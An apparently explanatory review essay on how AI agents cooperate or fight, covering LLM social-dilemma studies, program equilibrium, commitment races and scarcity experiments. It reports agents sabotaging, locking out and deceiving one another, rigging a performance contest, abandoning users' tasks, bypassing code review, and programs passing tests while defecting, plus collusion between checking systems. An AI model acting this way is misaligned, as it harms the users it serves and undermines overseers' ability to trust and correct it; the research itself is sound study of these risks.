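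Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules of the game instead of the size of the risk. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with extended reasoning and one without. Each model played every other model and itself in four social dilemmas.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another was a public goods game in which three players shared a pot that grew by half. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers receive that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other seller gets the lower price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, which drives both prices down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over more money to invest, and the other decides whether to share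 the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if the first doesn't invest and the second doesn't share.

The newer models nearly always defected when they played each game only once. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80% of the time.

The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under each arrangement. A score of 0% means they earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The scores measure payoffs, not how often the models cooperated. The last column is a calculation of what would happen if higher-earning models spread.

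| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single game** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| **Mediators** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% | 100% |
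| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Every arrangement raised the average, which is hard to explain if the models were just cooperating or defecting out of habit. Contracts and mediators worked best, as expected if the models were comparing payoffs, because both require less trust in the other players than repetition does. The models wrote and voted on the contracts and mediators' plans themselves. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, gained less from mediators because they often failed to delegate even when a suitable mediator was available.

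Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed from round to round, even though the models could see how each new partner had behaved. The models often defected before there was any record to judge. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs. Giving them the records of their partners' earlier partners reduced cooperation further, although in theory the extra information should help. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

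Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasons for their choices into 15 categories. The most common reasons under every arrangement were maximising one's own payoff and finding an equilibrium. Models often mentioned influencing or trusting others when games were repeated or partners could see their records, and 58% of the reasoning under reputation mentioned uncertainty about other players. Models rarely mentioned fairness or beating an opponent. The instructions had told every model to maximise its own points, so these reasons show that the models adopted the goal they were given, but are weak evidence of what they would pursue without one.

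To calculate the effect of selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and gradually increased the share of those that earned more. In single games, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and lowered everyone's payoffs. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection raised cooperation to between 90% and 100%. Each model's behaviour stayed the same, so the increase in cooperation came entirely from the changing mix of models. Tewolde and colleagues could not do this calculation for reputation, because agents that constantly change partners do not produce a separate payoff for each pair of models.

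### Why the results seem to disagree

Huynh and colleagues initially gave their models no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. This difference probably explains most of the cooperation that seemed to ignore incentives. When Huynh and colleagues stated a similar goal, three of the four models that had been paying at zero risk almost stopped paying or paid far less. The two studies have no model in common, but both used Qwen3 models from the same release. The smaller one defected in single games when told to maximise its points. The larger one paid 18 units at zero risk when it had no stated goal, and about 5 when it had one.

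Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Reasoning may explain part of it. Tewolde and colleagues asked every model except one to think step by step before choosing, whereas Huynh and colleagues asked only for a decision. But the exception, a version of Gemini that had to answer without reasoning, also defected in single games and did well under repetition, mediators and contracts.

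In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an agent trying to maximise its points should defect, however cautious it is. But in the shared-risk game, the best action depends on what the other players will do, and caution can justify contributing even when the risk is low. A model could therefore reason equally well in both games and still look less rational in the shared-risk game.

The studies also made different kinds of changes. Tewolde and colleagues added rules that took several sentences to explain, while Huynh and colleagues mostly changed one number in the instructions. When Tewolde and colleagues also changed a single number, setting the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their results looked more like those of Huynh and colleagues. Under repetition, the models achieved 86%, 77% and 84% of the possible gain, with no clear trend. When partners changed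 and models saw only each partner's own record, the figures were 54%, 41% and 32%, so cooperation fell as future rounds became more important.

The lack of a trend under repetition isn't evidence against the idea that agents calculate. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability of at least 1/2, so an agent that expected its partner to play grim trigger should cooperate at all three probabilities tested. A better test would have included a probability below 1/2. The fall in cooperation under reputation is harder to reconcile with calculation, since a longer future gives agents more reason to protect their records.

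Together, the studies suggest that language models can respond strongly to a new rule when they know their goal, but that many respond poorly to the size of a reward or risk. Suppose the operator of the shared service fines every heavy user. A fine of 3 points makes holding back the better choice, but a fine of half a point does not. An agent that calculates would ignore the small fine and obey the large one. Some current models might react to both the same way, just because the instructions mention a fine. Neither study tested this directly. An experiment that varied the goal, the reasoning and the size of the fine separately would show much more than comparing these two studies.

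### Knowing the better action without taking it

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models whether a player would earn more on average by paying 2 units every round in a group that reached the target, or by paying nothing in a group that missed it. Claude and Gemini answered correctly almost every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 84% of the time. At a risk of 10%, these three models nearly always answered that paying nothing would earn more. But the agents that gave these answers paid about 20 units whether the risk was low or high.

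Qwen3 answered all 90 times that paying nothing was better, even when the risk was 90% and that answer was wrong. Yet it paid 2 units a round until the last round. Every model answered every question about the rules correctly, so the mismatch between Qwen3's answers and its payments did not come from misreading the rules.

In game theory, rationality depends on what an agent chooses, so an agent that identifies the action with the higher expected payoff and then takes another is not rational. But the original instructions never told the models that making money was their goal. A model might have treated reaching the target as its task, in which case paying was a sensible way to do it. This reading fits Claude and Gemini fairly well, because both nearly stopped paying at zero risk once they had a different goal. It doesn't fit Grok, which kept paying after it had reached the target.

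The question also gave the model the group's outcome under each plan, whereas a player making the decision has to guess what the others will do. A very cautious player could agree that paying nothing earns more on average and still prefer to pay. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at zero risk, where caution would give no reason to pay.

Each question and each move was a separate request, with no memory of the others, so a model might never have compared the two plans when it chose its move. The models were therefore not necessarily acting against a judgement they had already made. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may calculate when asked a question but fall back on a default when asked to act. If so, asking a model to compare the options immediately before it moves could bring its move into line with its judgement, but they did not try this.

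GPT-4o failed more clearly in some of its replies to Tewolde and colleagues. It recognised that one action was better whatever the other player did, but in the same reply chose at random between actions to "stay unpredictable".

Predictions of how agents will respond to incentives should be based on what they do, so a model that can identify the right answer but doesn't act on it should not count as rational. That ability still matters to anyone trying to change the model's behaviour, because a model that can already tell which action is better may need only a clearer goal or time to reason. A model that misjudges which action is better could choose badly even if it faithfully follows its own reasoning.

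### Whether textbook games mislead

Models may have read about the prisoner's dilemma thousands of times in training, so a good performance could come from memory. Tewolde and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out the names of the games and giving the actions labels such as "A0". In one sample reply, Gemini still called its game "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The researchers report that models did best in this game and suspect this may be because it is simple or appears often in training data.

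Test results could be misleading if a model already knows the game from textbooks. A model that has learned that the correct answer is to defect would look calculating in a single game, and one that has read about tit-for-tat would look good at cooperating in a repeated game. Either might behave quite differently when negotiating for computing time, where nothing in the task resembles a textbook game.

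But familiarity doesn't explain all the results. Public goods games are also very well known, yet the models achieved only 33% of the possible gain when the game was repeated. They achieved 89% in a version of the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tried on AI agents before. Recognising a name doesn't explain the payments in the shared-risk game either, since most of the models kept paying at zero risk after Huynh and colleagues removed the game's name and every mention of climate.

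The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives further reasons to doubt that such games predict behaviour in real use. The games are much simpler than real situations, and small changes in framing can affect models more than the incentives do. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A model that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate by accident, which could give false reassurance about how a more capable successor would act. Gemini's perfect success rate in the shared-risk game could have given such false reassurance if Huynh and colleagues had tested it only at high risk, where its usual payment happened to be the best one.

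More realistic simulations would not solve all of these problems, because in a complicated setting it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or just reasoned badly. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore proposes studying narrower properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps a promise even when doing so leaves it worse off, how much it values future rewards, and whether it acts consistently when only the description of a game changes. Measuring each property across many tasks would make it harder for a model to rely on a memorised answer. Researchers could then use simulated games to check whether those measurements predict how groups of agents behave.

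The proposal depends on choosing the right properties, and so far it lists 27 candidates with little evidence about which ones matter. Simple games also have the advantage that researchers can calculate the best action exactly, which is usually impossible in more realistic tasks. Huynh and colleagues could not have shown that some payments were pure waste if the rules of their game had left any doubt about it.

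## Whether openness, binding agreements and capability prevent conflict

Software might be able to prove what it intends, which people cannot do, and this offers a hopeful reply to the case that rational agents will sometimes fight. Clifton describes how an AI agent could deal with private information by letting the other side examine a copy of it until they understood its strength and commitments. To deal with commitment problems, two agents could build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the earlier example of shifting power, A attacks because it can't trust B to hand over a share of the future prize. A successor built to give A 240 and B 160 would remove the need for trust.

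### Programs that read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the central example back to the 1980s. In it, A and B play a prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but each submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then cooperates or defects. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

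The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and defects, and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither gains by changing its program, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. The usual argument for defection doesn't apply here because it assumes that B's move stays the same whatever A does, and B's move depends on which program A submits.

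If each player must choose among three programs (this one, one that always cooperates and one that always defects), the payoffs are the same as in the earlier table for a mediator. The program replaces the mediator, so the players need no third party. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it was with the mediator.

Exact matching is fragile, because one extra space in B's code is enough to make both programs defect. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of the two charitable funds, each fund's AI system might contain code about that fund's own causes, so the two systems could never match. Agents built by different companies would have even less code in common.

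### Proof, simulation and similarity

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that use proof instead of matching. Such a program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided its proof system proves only true statements.

Two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even if their code is not identical. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under the theorem, if a system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and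 cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate.

Suppose the rule is changed slightly, so that a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This sounds more generous, but two copies of the program defect against each other, because "both defect" is now the statement that makes itself true. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that this program cooperates and gets 0 against one that defects unless it can prove cooperation, which gets 5. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The program that requires proof of cooperation can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects.

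Simulation is simpler than proof. In one design, a program cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that lasts about 100 steps on average, until one of them cooperates outright. Every earlier step then copies that cooperation. A player that always defects against this program gets 5 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, so it does much better by cooperating, which gets it 3.

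*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that this method works even on programs that are hard to interpret, which matters for language models. But with three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the number of simulations grows without limit unless the programs coordinate on when to stop. A program that can tell when it is being simulated could also cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

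*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) relaxes exact matching differently, by letting an agent cooperate with opponents similar enough to itself. Each agent needs only a number measuring how much the two differ. Agents built on the same model might have roughly that much information about each other without seeing any code.

### How much openness is enough

Partial openness may achieve nothing if what an agent reveals doesn't determine how it acts. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. Suppose B checks A's program by running it on a set of test cases. A could submit a program that cooperates in all the tests and defects in the real game. B would see nothing wrong and cooperate, and A would get 5. Since B can do the same, both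 players again face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how gradually increasing openness affects cooperation among eight simple programs. Their scale runs from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. In one set of calculations, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing an opponent it would cooperate with. At an openness of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium. When programs needed to be only 50% sure, cooperation became possible at an openness of 0.14 or less. When they needed certainty, it required complete openness. The sharp threshold partly depends on an unproved assumption about how some of the programs play each other. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still possible at high openness,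 but there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues consider this cooperation dangerous because they are mainly concerned with safety methods in which one AI system checks another. The more two such systems know about each other, the more easily they may collude.

Language models can already read simple strategies in code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right 84% of the time even when every meaningful name in the code had been replaced with a random string. At that accuracy, an agent would misjudge about one program in six and would sometimes trust one that defects.

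In the next experiment, agents built on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, wrote programs that received each other's code. After each set of ten rounds, the agents could study their opponent's last program and write a new one. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first set and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents dropped most of the code-reading and settled on simple rules much like tit-for-tat. Openness therefore mattered less once the agents could respond to what their opponents had done, so the experiment provides little evidence about games played only once.

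Agents that are free to share information can still fail to use it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a joint decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to single agents favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. These agents had no reason to hide anything, so agents with conflicting goals would probably do worse.

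### Revealing secrets on conditions

An agent may refuse inspection because the other side could use what it learns. In the earlier bargaining example, A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, so it offers B 25. A tough B expects 35 from fighting and rejects the offer. If an inspection could prove that B was tough, A would offer 35 and they could avoid the war. But suppose the inspection would also show A a flaw in B's defences that would let A take 10 from B. B would then end up with only 25, so it would rather fight.

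*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes that agents reveal their secrets only to others that have bound themselves to an agreement. B's program would reveal B's strength only if A's program was committed to leaving the flaw alone and giving B 40 when B is tough. A tough B then gets 40 instead of 35, and A gets 60 instead of the 45 it expects from war. A still gets 75 from a weak B, so its average rises from 69 to 72.

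They prove that agents with this ability can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this result shows that good outcomes are possible, not that agents will choose one of them.

They also suggest that AI agents could put this into practice by each placing a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment. The copies could read each other's full code, but could report back only what the agreement allowed. If a copy tried to send out a secret that another agent had refused to reveal, the environment would delete everything inside it. The agents would need to trust that the environment was sealed, but they would not need to trust a judge or mediator.

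No current AI system can do all this. An agent would have to show that the code it revealed was the code that controlled it. A neural network's commitments may also be spread across billions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand one another's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

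### Why openness may come too late

Clifton gives three reasons why even advanced AI systems might fail to use these methods. The first is that an AI system might be able to start a destructive conflict before it can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. It would then be little better than people at solving these problems.

A second reason is that if a system needs months to make itself easier to inspect, a competitor may get ahead in that time. In the example of shifting power, if A had fallen behind B because it spent its time becoming more open, it would have been safer staying closed.

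The third applies even to systems with plenty of time. Learning how willing a complex system is to fight may require simulating it in many situations, which takes a lot of computation. It may also be impossible to check that the system has revealed everything relevant.

Greater openness and stronger commitments could also do harm before they are reliable enough to help much. Clifton warns that if threats become more believable, agents may make more of them, and total losses from conflict could rise. Hammond and colleagues give the example of criminals who lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. Victims are more likely to pay if the criminals can bind themselves to restore the files, so binding commitments also make extortion more profitable.

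Commitments that work without human involvement are also hard to stop when they go wrong. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack disabled its leaders. This made the threat more believable, but would have left little chance to correct a mistake. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted it.

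### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments can start a race, because each side can gain by committing first. In the earlier example of incompatible demands, A can demand 70 or 50 of the prize and B can demand 50 or 30. If both make the higher demand, they fight, and A expects to get 45 and B expects to get 25. If A visibly binds itself to 70 before B has chosen, B gives in and takes 30, because it expects only 25 from fighting. If B binds itself to 50 first, A gives in and takes 50, because it expects only 45 from fighting.

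An agent that hurries to commit has less time to learn what the other is doing. If both commit at about the same time, both may make the higher demand, and then neither can back down. Openness increases the incentive to hurry, because a commitment can force the other side to give in only if that side can see it. Greater speed and openness could therefore make this kind of conflict more likely, even though openness would help prevent conflict caused by private information.

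Clifton suggests that agents could make commitments in layers. If their first demands clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, and if that fails, a third. This helps only if the agents bind themselves to the later procedures as firmly as to their demands.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed "safe Pareto improvements", which guarantee this without anyone having to predict how the agents will bargain.

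In the example of incompatible demands, A and B might agree in advance to split the prize 60 to 40 if their demands clash, instead of fighting. Each would then get 15 more than from war. But the agreement also removes the danger of demanding too much. A now does better with the higher demand whatever B does, getting 70 rather than 60 if B demands 30, and 60 rather than 50 if B demands 50. A should therefore always demand 70, and for similar reasons B should always demand 50, so their demands would always clash and A would get 60. If B would have given in without the agreement and let A have 70, the agreement leaves A 10 worse off.

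To avoid this, the two sides can tell their agents to choose demands exactly as they would if a clash meant war, and replace the war with the 60–40 split only after a clash has happened. Both sides then gain 15 if the demands clash, and nothing changes if they are compatible, so neither side can lose, however the agents choose their demands.

The method requires each side to verify that the other's agent is choosing as if it risked war. Otherwise, A could secretly tell its agent to demand 70 every time. The method therefore relies on the same openness and binding commitments as the others. The two sides must also agree on what replaces the war. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better than war for both, so they could fail to agree on this too, though they would then be no worse off than if they had never tried.

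A related proposal would make threats less harmful by giving an AI system a surrogate goal, something harmless that the system protects as strongly as what its owners value. In Clifton's example, the system would take a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat to its owners. A blackmailer could then get as much as before by threatening to simulate clouds, but carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

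### Copies of Claude with incompatible tasks

Most of these methods have been tried only in theory or in small games, which provide weak evidence of what current agents do when their tasks clash. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this in episodes where three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. The agents worked from separate machines, but the software ran on one machine they all shared. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed each episode for four hours.

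The software could be moved to only one language, so the agents were fighting over something they could not divide. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although they were copies of one model, they undid one another's work, shut one another out of the machine and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up and refused to escalate further. A truce required all three to agree on how to end the dispute. The remaining episodes ended without a settlement.

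Most episodes with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed the harmful code they had written and asked for a human to step in.

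The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster. An owner who looked only at how the episodes ended would miss the damage the agents did before making peace.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest. They wrote versions of the software in each language, measured their performance, and chose the best one. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When Rust won, the other two accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

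The contest resembles the lottery that Powell suggested for indivisible prizes. In theory, the loser of such a lottery has a reason to ignore the result, but the losing agents accepted theirs although nothing forced them to. An agent that cared only about its own task would have gone back to sabotage, unless it expected to lose that fight too. This suggests that Mythos 5 was partly following a habit of keeping agreements, as the third explanation of agents' behaviour predicts. As a result, two users did not get what they had asked for, under a deal they had never approved.

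### Whether reasoning makes agents free-ride

Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason at length may cooperate less than ordinary ones. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game in which players could pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, did much worse because they tended to free-ride, leaving others to pay for the common good.

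Tests on newer models suggest that reasoning is not the only cause of defection. Tewolde and colleagues tested a version of Gemini without reasoning, and it also defected in single games. Where free-riding earns the most points, a model may free-ride because it has reasoned correctly about the task.

The wording of the goal can also push agents towards cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports tests in which language models shared network capacity or acted as competing firms choosing how much to produce. When told to maximise their results over several rounds and that one side's gain need not be another's loss, the models tried to raise the total for everyone instead of playing the equilibrium, which is collusion when the players are competing firms.

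### Capability, disposition or setting

Capability alone cannot explain these results, since newer models made peace in Anthropic's experiment but defected in single games. But it does limit what agents can do, because an agent has to understand that its rivals have conflicting orders before it can propose a contest. Anthropic attributes the constant escalation of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 partly to their failure to consider what the others were trying to do. An agent can also use this understanding to lock its rivals out sooner.

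Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to separating capability from goals, because all their agents used the same model. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents told to use deception tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and were almost the only ones to write code designed to mislead. The agents told not to exploit anyone mostly wrote defences. The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents, so they deceived more because of their instructions than because it worked.

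Differences in the habits models learn in training probably explain part of the gap between Claude models that faced the same task. Anthropic's experiment does not establish how much, because the newer models were both more capable and differently trained. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files widely and got most of its changes accepted. A more capable model therefore does not always collaborate better, even when all the agents have the same goal.

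The setting best explains whether a conflict starts. Every Claude model fought when its copies had incompatible orders, and in other tests the same models cooperated or defected depending on the rules and the goal they were given. Disposition and capability matter more for how a conflict ends. Mythos 5 was much better than the older models at ending the dispute, but its agents would have had nothing to fight over if their instructions had all named the same language.

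## How scarcity, deadlines and expected change alter behaviour

The conditions agents work under also change over time. A shared service may slow down or gain capacity, and a task may have a deadline. According to the theory of repeated games, agents' expectations of the future often affect whether they cooperate or fight more than how much they have now, so scarcity does not necessarily lead to more fighting.

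### Shrinking and growing payoffs

Suppose a shared service permanently becomes half as useful, so the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fall from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. An agent now gains half as much by defecting once, but the later cooperation it would lose is also worth half as much, so cooperation still requires at least a 1/2 probability of another round. A fixed charge per round doesn't change this threshold either, because it lowers every payoff by the same amount. In this model, poverty matters only if it can end the game, since an agent without the resources to play another round has no future payoffs to lose.

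An expected decline in payoffs raises the continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.6 and payoffs shrink by a fifth each round. The next round then counts for 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 as much as this one, which is below the required 1/2. Against a partner that follows grim trigger, A can expect 3 / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 5.77 from always cooperating and 5 + 0.48 / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 5.92 from defecting. A should therefore defect in the first round, while payoffs are still at their highest. The same comparison applies in every later round with smaller payoffs, so A does not cooperate early and then defect once payoffs have fallen.

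Growing payoffs make cooperation easier to sustain. If payoffs rise by a fifth each round, a continuation probability of 0.45, normally too low for cooperation, has the same effect as 0.54 and can support it. The next table compares several kinds of change at a continuation probability of 0.6.

| What happens to the payoffs | A always cooperates | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| **They stay the same** | 7.50 | 6.50 |
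| **They shrink by a fifth each round** | 5.77 | 5.92 |
| **They grow by a fifth each round** | 10.71 | 7.57 |
| **They halve for this round only** | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| **They double for this round only** | 10.50 | 11.50 |

A shortage that agents expect to end makes cooperation easier, because an agent that defects gains little now and still loses as much later as it would in normal times. A brief windfall can instead tempt an agent to defect, even one that would have cooperated through the shortage.

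### Damage that agents cause themselves

Unlike in the earlier examples, where payoffs change regardless of what the agents do, a decline caused by defection gives agents a reason to cooperate. Suppose one defection ruins the shared service, so that mutual defection afterwards yields 0 instead of 1. A defector then gets 5 once and nothing more. Cooperation is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, so the threshold falls from 1/2 to 2/5. Even if payoffs also shrink by a fifth each round, the effective probability of 0.48 is above this new threshold.

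In a stochastic game, the state of the game depends on past play. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) simulated populations of players that tried simple strategies and copied the ones that did well. In each round, a player could give up 1 point to give its partner a benefit, which was 2 points if both had cooperated in the previous round and 1.2 otherwise. Cooperation took over in this game but failed when the benefit was fixed at either level. Defectors lost out because their partners cooperated less and the benefit of cooperation fell to 1.2 points.

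A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift shows how this works. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, *b*₁ the benefit in the good state and *b*₂ the benefit in the bad one. Suppose two such players are cooperating in a very long game and one defects once. The defector gets *b*₁ in that round. In the next round, both defect and get 0. In the third, they cooperate in the bad state and get *b*₂ − *c* each, after which the good state returns. Cooperating throughout would have earned 3(*b*₁ − *c*), so a single defection does not pay if

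3(*b*₁ − *c*) ≥ *b*₁ + *b*₂ − *c*, or 2*b*₁ − *b*₂ ≥ 2*c*.

If the benefit never changes, the condition simplifies to *b* ≥ 2*c*. With a cost of 1, neither a fixed benefit of 1.8 nor one of 1.2 meets it, but a game that moves between them does, because 2 × 1.8 − 1.2 = 2.4, which is more than 2.

How much players cooperate depends on how defection damages the shared resource. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight simple rules for how the players' moves could determine the next state. Cooperation evolved under only two, and in both, mutual cooperation led to the good state and mutual defection to the bad one. In a four-player version, cooperation reached 90% when any defection immediately reduced the value of the common pot to its minimum. It reached 77% when the damage grew with the number of defectors, 68% when the damage was delayed, and only 15% when defection did no damage. Similarly, an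 operator that adds capacity whenever agents overload its service could weaken their reason to hold back, because the service stays plentiful whatever they do.

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) finds that games that change over time can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the dilemma and on who interacts with whom.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

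Early experimental evidence on scarcity came from agents that used no language and learned only from reward. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes two games run at Google's DeepMind. In one, Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Hitting the other agent earned no reward. After thousands of games, agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful but fired much more often when apples were scarce.

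This is consistent with the theory, because scarcity in Gathering changes more than the scale of the payoffs. When apples are plentiful, a rival barely reduces the number an agent can collect, but when they are scarce, each apple the rival takes is one the agent can't have. The agent therefore benefits more from even a few moments without the rival.

Agents with larger neural networks, which could learn more complicated strategies, fired more often at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, where agents had to coordinate closely to catch prey as a group, those with larger networks cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues conclude that greater capacity can lead to more or less cooperation, depending on the situation. One explanation is that greater capacity helps agents learn profitable but difficult behaviour, which was disabling a rival in the first game and hunting together in Wolfpack.

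The Gathering agents learned to fight while training in an environment where resources were scarce, so incentives are enough to explain their behaviour. A language model usually first encounters scarcity in its instructions, and may respond for other reasons. Scarcity may leave it less capacity to consider anything beyond its own task. Or the instructions may resemble stories of desperate survivors, and the model may continue them the way such stories usually go.

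### Fewer turns to spare

An agent can run short of time. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate coding tasks in a shared set of files. One agent needed a change to a file that only the other, the owner, could edit. The rules required a reviewer to make or approve such changes, but the reviewer became unavailable after two warm-up tasks. The owner could still make the change without review, but it earned nothing for doing so and could not expect a favour in return, because its own tasks never depended on the other agent.

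The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for both agents and varied the number of turns the owner had for each task. The owner did the favour in 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with eight and none with four, although with four turns it still completed its own task 98% of the time. When the researchers kept the four-turn limit but told the owner to help if possible, it did the favour in 87% of tasks.

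Four turns were therefore enough to help. An owner that cared mainly about its own task might have responded to incentives by saving its turns in case it needed them. Or it might have been concentrating on its short task and never considered the other agent's problem. The effect of the instruction to help is consistent with both explanations, since the instruction changes the owner's goal and also draws attention to the request. Even with the full 15 turns, telling agents to edit only what their own task required also reduced favours to zero.

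In this experiment, less cooperation was partly a good thing, because the favours bypassed review and could do harm. In tasks with a hidden trap, about 45% of the favours done under the 15-turn limit broke something an absent team relied on, even though a safe alternative always existed. Under the eight-turn limit, owners helped half as often, but their favours were about as likely to do harm.

### Survival pressure

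*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studied five small language models that interacted over 30 rounds, each with a limited supply of energy. Every piece of text a model generated used some of its energy, and larger models used more. Models earned energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, and shared the reward if several answered the same one correctly. A model that ran out of energy shut down unless another model donated some. In some runs, each model's goal was to maximise its own energy, and in others, the group's total. The researchers then halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round.

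| | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds Qwen3-8B stayed active** | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
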